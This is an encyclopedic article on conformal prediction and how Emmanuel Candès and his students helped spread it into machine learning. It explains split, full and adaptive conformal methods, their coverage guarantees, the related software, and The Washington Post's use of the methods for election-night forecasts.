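# Emmanuel Candès, his students and the spread of conformal prediction in machine learning

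## Conformal prediction before 2019 and the people in Candès's group

Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that turns a predictive model's output into a prediction set, a set of answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance. The set is usually an interval for a numerical outcome, and might be a short list of diseases for a diagnosis. The procedure works with any model, from a straight line to a neural network, and needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed it from 1998 onwards. Emmanuel Candès, a statistician at Stanford University, began working on it about two decades later, and the papers he and his students and postdocs published from 2019 on helped bring it into machine learning.

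### Predictions without error bars

Early machine learning systems were often used where mistakes did little harm. Candès (2020), in *Conformal Prediction in 2020*, contrasted the film-rating predictors of fifteen years earlier with the more sensitive uses that followed, and gave the example of a model that predicts a student's grade average as 3.62. That number alone doesn't show whether the likely error is 0.05 or a full point. Candès (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in 2022*, named self-driving cars and disease diagnosis as areas where predictions feed critical decisions, and asked why prediction intervals are so rare. An admissions office could do more with a predicted range, such as 3.4 to 3.8, provided it knew how often such ranges contain the applicant's actual average.

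A model's errors are larger on new examples than on the data used to fit it, because fitting brings the model close to those particular examples. The obvious interval, which puts a margin containing 90% of the errors on the fitting data (the training residuals) around each new prediction, is therefore too narrow. Candès describes the gap between the two sets of errors as extreme for neural networks. In an illustration from the 2020 talk, a band fitted to contain 90% of outcomes contained only 72.31% of new ones.

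### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the most common version of the procedure, measures the model's errors on examples that were not used to fit it. It has four steps.

1. Divide the labelled data into two parts and fit the model on the first part.
2. For each of the n examples in the second part, the calibration set, compute a conformity score. This is a number that grows as the true answer fits the model's prediction less well. For numerical outcomes the simplest choice is the absolute error.
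3. Choose an error level α, the miss rate that is acceptable (α = 0.1 asks for 90% coverage). Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, keep every candidate answer whose score is no larger than the threshold.

Suppose a university reserves the records of 99 past students for calibration and sets α = 0.1. Then (99+1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 0.2 and the model predicts 3.6 for a new applicant, the prediction set runs from 3.4 to 3.8.

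The user can choose another score. With absolute errors, every interval has the same width, which works poorly when some cases are much harder to predict than others. Dividing each error by an estimate of how noisy that case is makes the width vary, as does conformalized quantile regression, the first of the Candès group's well-known methods. For classification, the score can be minus the probability that the model assigns to a label, and the prediction set then contains every label whose probability is above some threshold. In their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) call the choice of score the single most important decision in practice. Coverage alone is easy to get, since a rule that ignored the input and returned all possible answers nine times out of ten, and none the tenth time, would also have 90% coverage. A conformal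 set's usefulness depends on its size, which depends on the model and the score.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption. Scoring the new input's true answer gives n+1 scores in total, including the n calibration scores. None of these n+1 examples was used to fit the model, so their scores are also exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1.

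Write k for ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, and that happens exactly when the new score ranks k-th or lower among all n+1. The probability of this is k/(n+1), and because k comes from rounding (n+1)(1−α) up by less than one,

1−α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1).

The lower bound holds with or without ties, since equal scores can only add to the coverage. The upper bound requires the scores to be distinct, as they normally are when outcomes are continuous. Where ties can occur, Angelopoulos and colleagues raise the upper bound by the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. In the example with 99 students, the bounds are 90% and 91%, and coverage without ties is exactly 90%.

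The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new case, which matters when there is little data. With ten calibration examples and α = 0.1, the rule uses the tenth smallest score as the threshold, and the new score falls at or below it with probability 10/11, or 91%. Using the ninth smallest would give only 9/11, or 82%, even though nine is 90% of ten. With fewer than nine examples, k is larger than n, so there is no kth smallest score to use as a threshold and the procedure has to return every possible answer.

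This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A bad model produces large scores, a high threshold and wide sets, but the coverage is the same. The argument does require keeping the calibration data separate from every earlier choice. If an analyst compares two models on the calibration set, picks the one with the smaller error and then calibrates it on the same examples, the guarantee no longer holds, because the model was chosen for its performance on those examples and not on the new case.

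### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The probability in the proof is an average over both the random draw of the new case and the random draw of the calibration set. A hospital that calibrates a model once and uses it for a year has only one calibration set, and may want to know what coverage that set gives.

If the examples are independent draws and the scores have no ties, the distribution of coverage is known exactly. Once the threshold is fixed, coverage is the share of all future scores at or below it. Because the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, this share has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which is Beta(k, n+1−k). For n = 99 and α = 0.1, that is Beta(90, 10). Its mean is 90% and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. With n = 999, it falls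 to about 1 point.

With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, there is roughly a 6% chance that the threshold's true coverage is below 85%, and the procedure gives the user no way to tell. A cautious user can take the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th, which cuts the chance of falling short of 90% to about 6% but makes the sets wider. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the general method and point out that it requires more than exchangeability, because without independent draws even a large calibration set may not resemble future cases.

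### Marginal and conditional coverage

Even with a very large calibration set, the 90% coverage rate is an average over inputs, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the stronger property that the rate holds for a given input or group of inputs.

Prediction sets can meet a 90% coverage guarantee overall while containing the true value for 95% of patients in one group and only 50% in another. If 800 of 900 patients are in the first group and 100 in the second, the sets miss the true value for 40 patients in the first and 50 in the second. The total is 90 misses in 900, exactly the 10% that the guarantee allows, but more than half of them fall on a ninth of the patients.

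If the hospital knows the groups beforehand, it can calibrate each one separately, and the proof above then applies within each. But each group then has less calibration data. Of 99 calibration patients, about 11 would come from the smaller group, so that group's threshold has to be its largest score, and the standard deviation of its coverage is nearly 8 percentage points. Guaranteeing 90% coverage at every individual input is impossible in general without additional assumptions, and much of the work after 2019 has been on useful intermediate guarantees.

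### From Vovk and Gammerman to Carnegie Mellon

Full conformal prediction, the original version, does not split the data. For each candidate answer, it adds the new input with that answer to the n labelled examples, refits the model on all n+1, and keeps the answer if its score is small enough compared with the rest. This uses all the data for both fitting and calibration, but it requires refitting the model for every candidate, using a method whose result does not depend on the order of the examples.

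Full conformal prediction has the same averaged coverage guarantee as the split version, but the Beta calculation does not carry over because the scores all depend on one another through the shared model. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which coverage is zero on the analyst's dataset with probability close to α. They designed the score to fail this way, and ordinary scores seem to behave much better. Candès reported a test on votes in the 2020 US presidential election, with 1,200 randomly chosen counties as labelled data and 1,876 others to predict. Full conformal prediction at a 90% target, with a score built on quantile regression, covered 89.8%, 89.5% and 88.3% of the test counties in three runs. The random split made the counties exchangeable, but a forecaster on election night cannot choose the labelled counties at random.

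Gammerman, Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the first form of the idea in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders followed in 1999. Related ideas in statistics date from the 1940s, including rank tests and Samuel Wilks's research on tolerance regions, which are ranges built to contain a stated share of a population. Vovk and his colleagues also drew on Andrei Kolmogorov's attempts to define randomness. Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version in 2002 under the name "inductive confidence machines". It avoids the refitting, which helps most with models that are slow to train. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in a book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), and Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman had applied conformal prediction to neural networks by 2007. A yearly conference on the subject has run since 2012. The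 main theorem, the practical algorithm and the first neural network applications therefore all came before the work of Candès's group.

The field lacked a large audience among statisticians, and work at Carnegie Mellon University helped it reach one. Jing Lei went there after a Berkeley doctorate in 2010 and a year at Google, according to Lei's page *Jing Lei*. In 2014 Lei and Larry Wasserman published a paper on distribution-free prediction bands. In 2018 Lei, Max G'Sell, Alessandro Rinaldo, Ryan Tibshirani and Wasserman extended the approach to regression in general and proved the upper bound on coverage given above. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the 2018 paper seminal and, like much of the later literature, follow its notation.

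In the 2020 talk, Candès listed Vovk, Jing Lei and Wasserman as "pioneers". By 2022 he reserved that word for Vovk and Shafer and presented Lei and Wasserman as "evangelists". The later wording fits the chronology better, but it may understate the contribution of the Carnegie Mellon group, whose 2018 paper contained new theorems as well as advocacy.

### Candès and the people around him

Candès holds the Barnum-Simons Chair in Mathematics and Statistics at Stanford. He earned his doctorate there in 1998 and taught at the California Institute of Technology before returning. Stanford University's *Emmanuel Candes* page lists a MacArthur Fellowship in 2017 and many prizes in optimisation, information theory and applied mathematics, so he was prominent well before he wrote about conformal prediction.

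Yaniv Romano came to the group from electrical engineering. Romano earned a doctorate at the Technion in Israel, held a postdoctoral position with Candès from 2018 to 2020, then returned to the Technion and has been a tenured associate professor there since August 2025 (Romano, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2025). According to USC Marshall's *Marshall Faculty Publications, Awards, and Honors* (2025), Matteo Sesia was a doctoral student of Candès and joined the University of Southern California in 2020. Sesia has been a tenured associate professor there since April 2025.

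Stephen Bates also wrote a Stanford thesis under Candès and then, according to his *About me* page, went to the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoc with Michael I. Jordan. Bates became an assistant professor at MIT in September 2023, according to the MIT School of Engineering's *Stephen Bates* page. The Berkeley period matters for questions of credit because Bates wrote several of the best-known later papers with Jordan and with Anastasios Angelopoulos of Berkeley, who was never a student of Candès.

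Lihua Lei, who is easy to confuse with Jing Lei, co-wrote several of the same papers. Stanford GSB's *Lihua Lei* page lists a 2019 doctorate from Berkeley and a current position as associate professor of economics at the business school. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Emmanuel Jean Candès* entry lists Evan Patterson, a co-author of the 2019 paper on conformalized quantile regression, as a student of Candès with a 2020 doctorate. The entry omits Bates and Sesia, so its total of 16 students is too low.

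Four more researchers appear repeatedly in the later work. Isaac Gibbs worked with Candès on prediction sets for data that change over time. John Cherian worked with Lenny Broner on *The Washington Post*'s election-night forecasts, and with Gibbs and Candès on conditional coverage. Ying Jin, Zhimei Ren and Candès studied how much hidden differences between treated and untreated patients could undermine conclusions about a treatment's effect on an individual.

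Candès lists three people as "collaborators": Rina Foygel Barber of the University of Chicago, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani. Neither Ramdas nor Tibshirani was his student. Tibshirani co-authored the 2018 Carnegie Mellon paper, so he was working on conformal prediction before the Stanford group first published on it.

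## 2019 to 2022: methods for neural networks and changing data

### Conformalized quantile regression

Split conformal prediction with absolute errors gives every applicant an interval of the same width. If college grades vary little among applicants from one school and a great deal among those from another, the intervals are too wide for the first school and too narrow for the second, and most of the grades outside them come from the second.

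By 2008, Papadopoulos, Gammerman and Vovk had divided each error by an estimate of how noisy the case is. This is only a partial remedy, because the estimate has to come from the training errors. For a large neural network, those errors can be close to zero everywhere and give little idea of where it will do badly on new cases. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), Romano, Patterson and Candès instead trained the model to predict the two ends of the interval.

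They did this with quantile regression, a statistical method from 1978. Ordinary regression estimates the average outcome for a given input, while quantile regression estimates a level that the outcome stays below with a given probability. To estimate the 95th percentile, training uses a penalty called the pinball loss, which is 0.95 per unit when the outcome is above the estimate and 0.05 per unit when it is below. An analyst who wants 90% coverage can fit the 5th and 95th percentiles and use the range between them. This range widens where outcomes are noisy, but it isn't guaranteed to reach 90% coverage with a finite dataset, and neural networks often make it too narrow.

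Conformalized quantile regression corrects the range on a calibration set. If lower(x) and upper(x) are the fitted percentiles, the conformity score of a candidate answer y is

s(x, y) = max{lower(x) − y, y − upper(x)}.

The score is positive when y lies outside the range and negative when it lies inside. The threshold Q is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest calibration score, as before, and the prediction set runs from lower(x) − Q to upper(x) + Q. Suppose the fitted range for an applicant is 3.3 to 3.9. An actual average of 4.0 would score 0.1, and one of 3.5 would score −0.2. If Q is 0.05, the interval becomes 3.25 to 3.95. If the fitted ranges were too wide, Q is negative. A Q of −0.05 would shrink the interval to 3.35 to 3.85. The usual coverage proof still applies because it holds for any score.

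Romano and his co-authors tested the method on eleven public datasets, including medical spending, bike rentals and concrete strength. They split each dataset 20 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and used half of the training data for fitting and half for calibration. They divided the outcomes in each dataset by their mean absolute value to make interval lengths comparable. The averages at a 90% target were as follows.

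| Method | Length (random forest) | Coverage | Length (neural network) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, fixed width | 2.24 | 89.99% | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Split conformal, scaled errors | 1.82 | 89.95% | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.41 | 90.33% | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| Quantile regression, uncalibrated | 2.23 | 92.62% | 1.49 | 88.51% |

The new method produced shorter intervals than both older conformal methods on ten of the eleven datasets. The comparison with uncalibrated quantile regression is harder to interpret because Romano and colleagues tuned the percentile levels for their own method but fixed them at 5% and 95% for the uncalibrated one.

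In a simulated example in Candès's 2022 slides, the prediction intervals had an average length of 2.91 with split conformal prediction and 2.18 with the new method, with coverage near 91% for both. The 2019 paper also gives 2.91 for split conformal prediction, but 1.99 for the new method. The new method's intervals were therefore about 25% shorter in the slides and 32% shorter in the paper.

Danijel Kivaranovic, Kory Johnson and Hannes Leeb independently proposed a similar method in 2019. It divides the distance outside the range by the distance from the median to the nearer end. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) found that the Stanford version gave the narrowest average intervals on all twelve datasets they tried, although some of the differences were tiny. They also recommended using 70% to 90% of the data for fitting, rather than the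 half used in the original experiments.

### Adaptive prediction sets for classifiers

Classifiers that keep every label above a single probability threshold, say 0.12, have a similar defect. An image with one label at 0.97 gets a set containing just that label, but an image with ten labels near 0.1 gets an empty set, which is certain to be wrong. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, started from the method one would use if the true probabilities were known, which is to add labels from the most to the least likely until their total probability reaches 90%. Among methods that don't use random numbers, this gives the smallest set with 90% coverage for each input.

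A trained classifier's probabilities are only estimates, so the total needs calibrating. The score for each calibration example is roughly the sum of the probabilities of all labels from the most probable down to the true one. The threshold computed from these scores replaces 90% as the total to reach. For an overconfident network, the total might have to be 95% to achieve 90% coverage.

Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08 to labels a, b, c and d. The running totals are 0.50, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. Adding labels in that order until the total reaches 0.90 gives the set {a, b, c}, while a calibrated threshold of 0.95 gives all four labels. For an easier input with a probability of 0.96 on label a, the 0.95 threshold gives {a} alone.

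Always including the label that crosses the line would make the sets slightly larger than necessary, so the full method subtracts a random fraction, between 0 and 1, of each label's probability from its score. In the example, label d is included only if its score is at most 0.95. The method must therefore subtract at least 0.05 of the label's 0.08 probability, which happens with probability 3/8. If the estimated probabilities are correct, the randomised scores have the same uniform distribution for every input, so one threshold works for both easy and hard cases.

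In simulations with ten classes, all the methods had 90% marginal coverage. To check conditional coverage, Romano and colleagues searched for the slice of the input space, containing at least a tenth of the data, where coverage was worst. Their sets had close to 90% coverage there, while the older methods had much less, even when given the true probabilities. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the new sets also had good coverage in the worst slice when used with a neural network. With a random forest, coverage there was too low for every method, apparently because the forest estimated the probabilities badly.

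Adaptive sets can become very large when there are many classes. The standard image collection ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a network typically spreads a little probability over hundreds of implausible ones. Reaching a total of 95% may then require adding dozens of labels whose order is mostly noise. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2021), Angelopoulos, Bates, Jitendra Malik and Jordan addressed this by adding a penalty λ × max{0, rank − k} to each label's score, which makes labels ranked below k progressively harder to include. The calibration scores include the same penalty, so the coverage guarantee still holds. On ImageNet, their sets were often five to ten times smaller than those from a baseline that only rescaled the network's probabilities. However, a very large penalty would make nearly all sets the same size, so they would again fail to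 adapt to the difficulty of each image.

### The limit on conditional coverage

Both methods aim at conditional coverage but guarantee only marginal coverage. Candès and his collaborators had already shown that a stronger guarantee would require larger prediction sets. Exact conditional coverage was known to be impossible without further assumptions, so Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered the weaker requirement of at least 1−α coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. With α = δ = 0.1, this means at least 90% coverage in every group containing at least a tenth of patients.

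Marginal coverage of 1−αδ, here 99%, is enough to meet the requirement. The sets then miss at most 1% of all patients. Even if every miss fell in one group containing 10% of patients, that group's miss rate would be at most 1%/10%, or 10%.

The main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better. Let L(p) be the shortest average interval length that gives marginal coverage p when the distribution is known. If no single input value has positive probability, any method that meets the requirement for all distributions has an expected length of at least

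min over c in [0, 1] of (1−α)/(1−cα) × L(1−cαδ).

Setting c = 1 gives L(1−αδ), the length of the simple solution. Smaller values of c mean returning an empty set some of the time and an even wider interval the rest of the time.

The word "every" makes this difficult. When inputs are continuous, no two patients match exactly, so no one can tell from a finite dataset whether an outcome is random or depends on the patient's features in an extremely jagged way. In the second case, the patients the method misses have different features from the rest and so form their own group. If the method missed 2% of patients, those patients and another 8% would make up a tenth of the population, with a miss rate of 20%. The only protection is to miss no more than 1% of patients overall.

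How much the interval widens depends on the distribution. With normally distributed errors of constant spread, a 99% interval is about 1.6 times as wide as a 90% interval. If δ is 0.01, the required coverage is 99.9% and the interval is twice as wide as the 90% interval. For outcomes with more extreme values, such as medical bills, the interval would widen by much more.

Restricting the groups makes the problem easier. Barber and colleagues gave a version of split conformal prediction for a chosen collection of groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. Its intervals are close to the best of their type if the collection is simple enough for the amount of calibration data, but Barber and colleagues warned that the intervals could be hard to compute. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès later developed a more practical approach.

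Good scores can still work well on ordinary data. Sesia and Candès proved that conformalized quantile regression approaches the ideal interval and achieves conditional coverage in the limit if the fitted percentiles approach the true ones as the data grow and some regularity conditions hold. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because it assumes that the model can learn the distribution. If the model fails to learn it, the intervals still have marginal coverage.

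In *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, Min, Peng and Zou (2026) separated the remaining error into three parts: error in estimating the score, error from the finite calibration set, and a mismatch between the threshold used and the right one for a particular input. A larger calibration set mainly reduces the second part, so a hospital with ample calibration data but a poor score could still produce unreliable prediction sets for some patients.

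### Measuring conditional coverage

Researchers have lacked a reliable way to test whether a given model falls short in this way. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) train a second model to predict, from the input alone, whether the prediction set will contain the true answer. If conditional coverage holds at 90%, no model can outperform a constant forecast of 90%. If the second model does better than that on fresh data, this is evidence that coverage varies with the input, and the size of its advantage gives a conservative estimate of how much.

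In a simulation with eight features, only one of which affected the noise, coverage differed from 90% by 9.8 percentage points on average. The new measure gave an estimate of 9.1 points from 1,500 test cases. A popular alternative, which compares coverage between clusters of inputs, gave 1.6 points, almost the same as the 1.4 it gave for ideal sets with no deviation. The worst-slice measure overstated the deviation, giving coverage of only 79% for the ideal sets. Romano, Sesia and Candès had reduced that bias in 2020 by choosing the slice on one part of the test data and measuring coverage on another, so this criticism applies less to their results.

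The new measure also supports the 2019 method. In a simple simulation with one feature, Braun and colleagues estimated an average deviation of 7.6 points for fixed-width intervals and 1.5 for conformalized quantile regression. Across twelve real datasets, methods designed for conditional coverage came closest to achieving it, but better conditional coverage often meant larger sets. A low estimate doesn't prove that coverage is even, because a weak second model may miss a real pattern.

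### Weighting for a known shift

All of these methods assume that calibration and test data are exchangeable. A hospital that calibrates a model on one population and uses it on another breaks this assumption. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas showed how to correct for the difference by weighting each calibration example by how common its input is in the new population relative to the old one (the likelihood ratio). If older patients make up 20% of the calibration data and 40% of the new population, each older patient gets a weight of 2 and each younger patient a weight of 0.75.

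The threshold is then the smallest value for which the calibration scores at or below it hold at least a share 1−α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is treated as infinite. With equal weights, this is the ordinary split rule. If cases like the new one are rare in the calibration data, its weight can exceed a share α of the total, and the method then returns every possible answer.

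Gibbs and Candès (2021) pointed out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that this approach requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same, and the analyst to know the likelihood ratio or estimate it very accurately. The first condition can hold when the ages of patients change, but it fails when a new treatment changes how patients of the same age recover.

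In medical studies, the ratio is sometimes known or can be estimated. Lihua Lei and Candès used weighting to predict how a treated patient would have fared without treatment, correcting for differences between treated and untreated patients. Jin, Ren and Candès extended the method to differences that are not recorded in the data. Candès, Lei and Ren also used weighting to give lower bounds on survival times when some patients leave a study before their outcome is known.

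### Adaptive conformal inference

Nobody can write down a likelihood ratio for next month's stock market. Gibbs and Candès considered data that arrive one at a time, where the true answer becomes known after each prediction and the distribution may change in any way. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, replaces the fixed error level α with a working level α(t) and updates it after each answer:

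α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size the user chooses. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stays steady only when the miss rate is 10%.

The long-run guarantee follows from this arithmetic. If the working level falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so it cannot miss and the level rises. If the level goes above 1, the method returns an empty set, which must miss, and the level falls. Starting from 0.1, twelve misses in a row would bring the level to −0.008, and the next eight sets would include everything. The level can therefore never leave the range from −γ to 1+γ. Since it equals its starting value α₁ plus γ times the sum of all the terms α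 − err(t), that sum is bounded too. After T predictions, the difference between the actual miss rate and α is at most

(max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ)/(Tγ).

With α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.91/10, or about 0.091. This guarantees only that the miss rate is between about 1% and 19%, but after 10,000 predictions the bound is below one percentage point. It holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses.

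Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, using a standard forecasting model refitted to the previous 1,250 trading days. They measured coverage over two-year windows for twelve stocks. The adaptive method performed well on all twelve, and they displayed four on which a fixed error level clearly failed. For one of these, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method kept coverage near 90%.

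The results still depended heavily on the choice of score. The successful version divided each error by the predicted volatility, which kept the scores fairly stable over time. With undivided errors, coverage swung much further from the target. The method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction, which rules out uses such as predicting five-year survival. The original paper left delayed answers as an open problem.

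A larger γ reacts faster to change but makes the working level fluctuate more. In theory, the best γ is proportional to the square root of the speed at which the ideal level moves, but the user doesn't know that speed. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès ran several values of γ side by side and averaged their working levels, giving more weight to those that had recently done well. On the stock data, the results matched those from the single γ they had picked by hand.

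### Empty sets and the long-run guarantee

An uninformative rule can also meet a long-run guarantee. If it returns every possible answer for nine steps and an empty set on the tenth, then repeats, it has 90% long-run coverage on any data. Barber and colleagues had called the random version, which returns every answer with 90% probability and an empty set otherwise, "meaningless" in their work on conditional coverage. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also describes coverage averaged over a stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

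Candès presented long-run coverage as the "minimum" goal and coverage near 90% at every step as the "ambitious" one. The stock charts cannot show that the second goal was met, because the ten-step cycle would look just as good over a two-year window. However, Gibbs and Candès proved that the chance of a miss at each step stays close to α on average if the environment changes slowly, the score and calibration data stay fixed, and the process has reached a steady state. The cycle does not have this property, since its chance of a miss is always 0 or 1. The proof relies on assumptions that the long-run guarantee does not need, and Gibbs and Candès did not expect them to hold exactly in practice.

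Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, studied how much the guarantee worsens coverage at individual steps when the data are in fact independent draws from one source. They added up, over T predictions, how far the coverage at each step, given the past, was from 90%. For split conformal prediction, this total grows no faster than √T, so the average error per step shrinks towards zero. For the ten-step cycle, the total is 0.18T, so the average stays at 0.18.

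They then required the miss rate to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every possible sequence. The smallest total error any method can guarantee grows like √T if β is at most 1/2 and like T^β if β is larger, so only the stricter long-run guarantees worsen the growth rate. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size corresponds to β = 1, the strictest case, where the average error per step cannot shrink to zero.

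The change at 1/2 occurs because random variation in the number of misses grows with the square root of the number of predictions. A perfectly calibrated method with a 10% miss rate will typically be about 9 misses away from its expected count after 1,000 predictions, and about 300 away after a million. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.01 is guaranteed to stay within 91 misses of the expected count, however long it runs. Over a million predictions, it therefore has to correct for random variation that needs no correction.

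Letting the step size shrink over time helps, but Gui and colleagues proved, for a variant that updates the threshold directly, that the total error still grows faster than necessary for every β between 0 and 1. A simpler method achieves the best rate. It uses ordinary split conformal prediction, except that it returns the full set when another miss would break the long-run limit and the empty set when another hit would. For β below 1/2, the expected number of hits and misses that these exceptions reverse stays bounded however long the method runs, and it was close to zero in simulations of 250,000 steps with β = 0.3.

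The sets in the objection can therefore serve as a rare safeguard, and the long-run guarantee need not make the other sets uninformative. However, these results measure the loss of informativeness on data whose distribution does not change. Adaptive conformal inference was designed for distributions that drift, and how to keep the sets informative in that case is still an open question.

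## From 2020: tutorials, software, users and the dispute over the guarantee's value

### Tutorials, a lecture and a textbook

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) wrote *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* for engineers who already have a trained model and want error bounds for it, whereas most of the papers described so far assume a reader trained in statistics. The first version came out in 2021. The tutorial begins with an image classifier and about 500 labelled images not used in training, and produces a working prediction set in a few lines of Python. The code for conformalized quantile regression has only three statements. Each code sample comes with a notebook that runs the method on real data.

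Later chapters cover shifting data, outliers and coverage within groups, with worked examples on tumour images, weather forecasts and toxic online comments. Angelopoulos and Bates present conformal prediction as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty into a rigorous one. They credit the coverage theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders.

Some statisticians found conformal prediction suspiciously easy. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, compared it to spinning straw into gold, as the miller's daughter must in Rumpelstiltskin. In *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*, a tutorial for another machine learning conference, Barber gave a reason to want distribution-free guarantees anyway. An analyst can test whether a model's assumptions hold, but that test may itself require further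 assumptions.

The International Conference on Machine Learning hosted workshops on distribution-free methods in 2021 and 2022. At the second, Jordan and Barber gave talks, and Bates moderated a panel with Candès, the economist Victor Chernozhukov and the computer vision researcher Pietro Perona. Later that year Candès gave the Breiman lecture at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences, on conformal prediction. In the abstract, he wrote that the methods were "becoming all the rage in academia and industry alike".

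Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote their textbook for people who want to prove new results. It collects proofs from scattered papers, adds exercises and assumes roughly a first-year graduate course in statistics. For practical use, they recommend the earlier tutorial.

### Software and use by companies

Candès's group released code with many of its papers, including the packages cqr for quantile regression, arc for classification, cfcausal for treatment effects and conditionalconformal for conditional guarantees. General libraries such as MAPIE, which follows the conventions of the Python library scikit-learn, and TorchCP, which works with PyTorch networks, then added conformalized quantile regression and adaptive prediction sets. In R, Ryan Tibshirani's early package conformalInference handles only regression and has had no update since 2019. The newer predictset also covers classification,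 including the penalised sets for problems with many classes.

This software's users are harder to identify. In a 2022 lecture, Candès said that conformal predictions were "in production at major tech companies", but he named no company or product on the slide. Romano lists unrestricted research awards of $43,500 from Verily and $50,000 from Citi, which are evidence of industry interest but not of use in a product.

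### Election night at The Washington Post

The best-documented use is in The Washington Post's election-night forecasts. Partial counts can mislead because the places that report first differ from the rest. Bronner, Johri and Bowers (2020), in *Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post*, described an early model that updated its forecasts using how precincts' results vary together. They tested it on Virginia's 2019 legislative elections. For the 2020 presidential election, Lenny Bronner and John Cherian used conformalized quantile regression. *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (Stanford News, 2021) calls this the method's first real-world application.

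The Washington Post's election-night model compares each fully counted county's result with its result in the previous election and relates the change to the county's demographics. The published code, *2020-election-night-model* (2020), uses quantile regression for the central prediction and adds a conformal step for the intervals. If a party won 10,000 votes in a county in 2016 and the predicted change is between +5% and +20%, the interval for 2020 runs from 10,500 to 12,000 votes.

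Jeremy Bowers, the newspaper's director of engineering, said the tool was "not designed to call races or predict outcomes", according to Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020). The display showed the outstanding votes as a shaded gradient with no average marked, because Bronner had learned from researchers that readers given an average tend to ignore the uncertainty. The model nevertheless pointed strongly for several days to Joe Biden winning Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and he won all three. Those wins are weak evidence about the intervals, because errors in similar states tend to go the same way and three results are too few to show whether a 90% interval has 90% coverage.

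In Candès's test on randomly chosen counties, a simple linear regression did as well as quantile regression, with coverage of 89.6%, 90.2% and 89.9% in three runs. On election night, however, eastern counties and small communities with more in-person voting tend to report early. The threshold is then based on errors in those places, and errors may be larger in the counties that report later. If errors are normally distributed and 50% larger in the West, an interval with 90% coverage in the East has only about 73% coverage in the West.

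Bronner and Cherian therefore had to assume that changes since 2016 in the counted areas would carry over to similar counties. They tested this assumption on every presidential election from 1992 onward and found that the predictions closely matched the results. The Washington Post's later package, *elex-live-model*, can also run the model on a past election, using only the results from places that have reported so far in the current one, and calculate the error. This shows whether those places would have been a good guide in that election.

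Gibbs and Candès replayed the 2020 count with the counties ordered by time zone and measured coverage over the latest 300 counties. With a fixed error level, coverage fell when the count moved into a new time zone, while adaptive conformal inference kept it close to 90%. However, in the replay each county's result was available before the next prediction. A newsroom has to predict all the outstanding counties at once, so it can't wait for misses in California before widening the intervals there.

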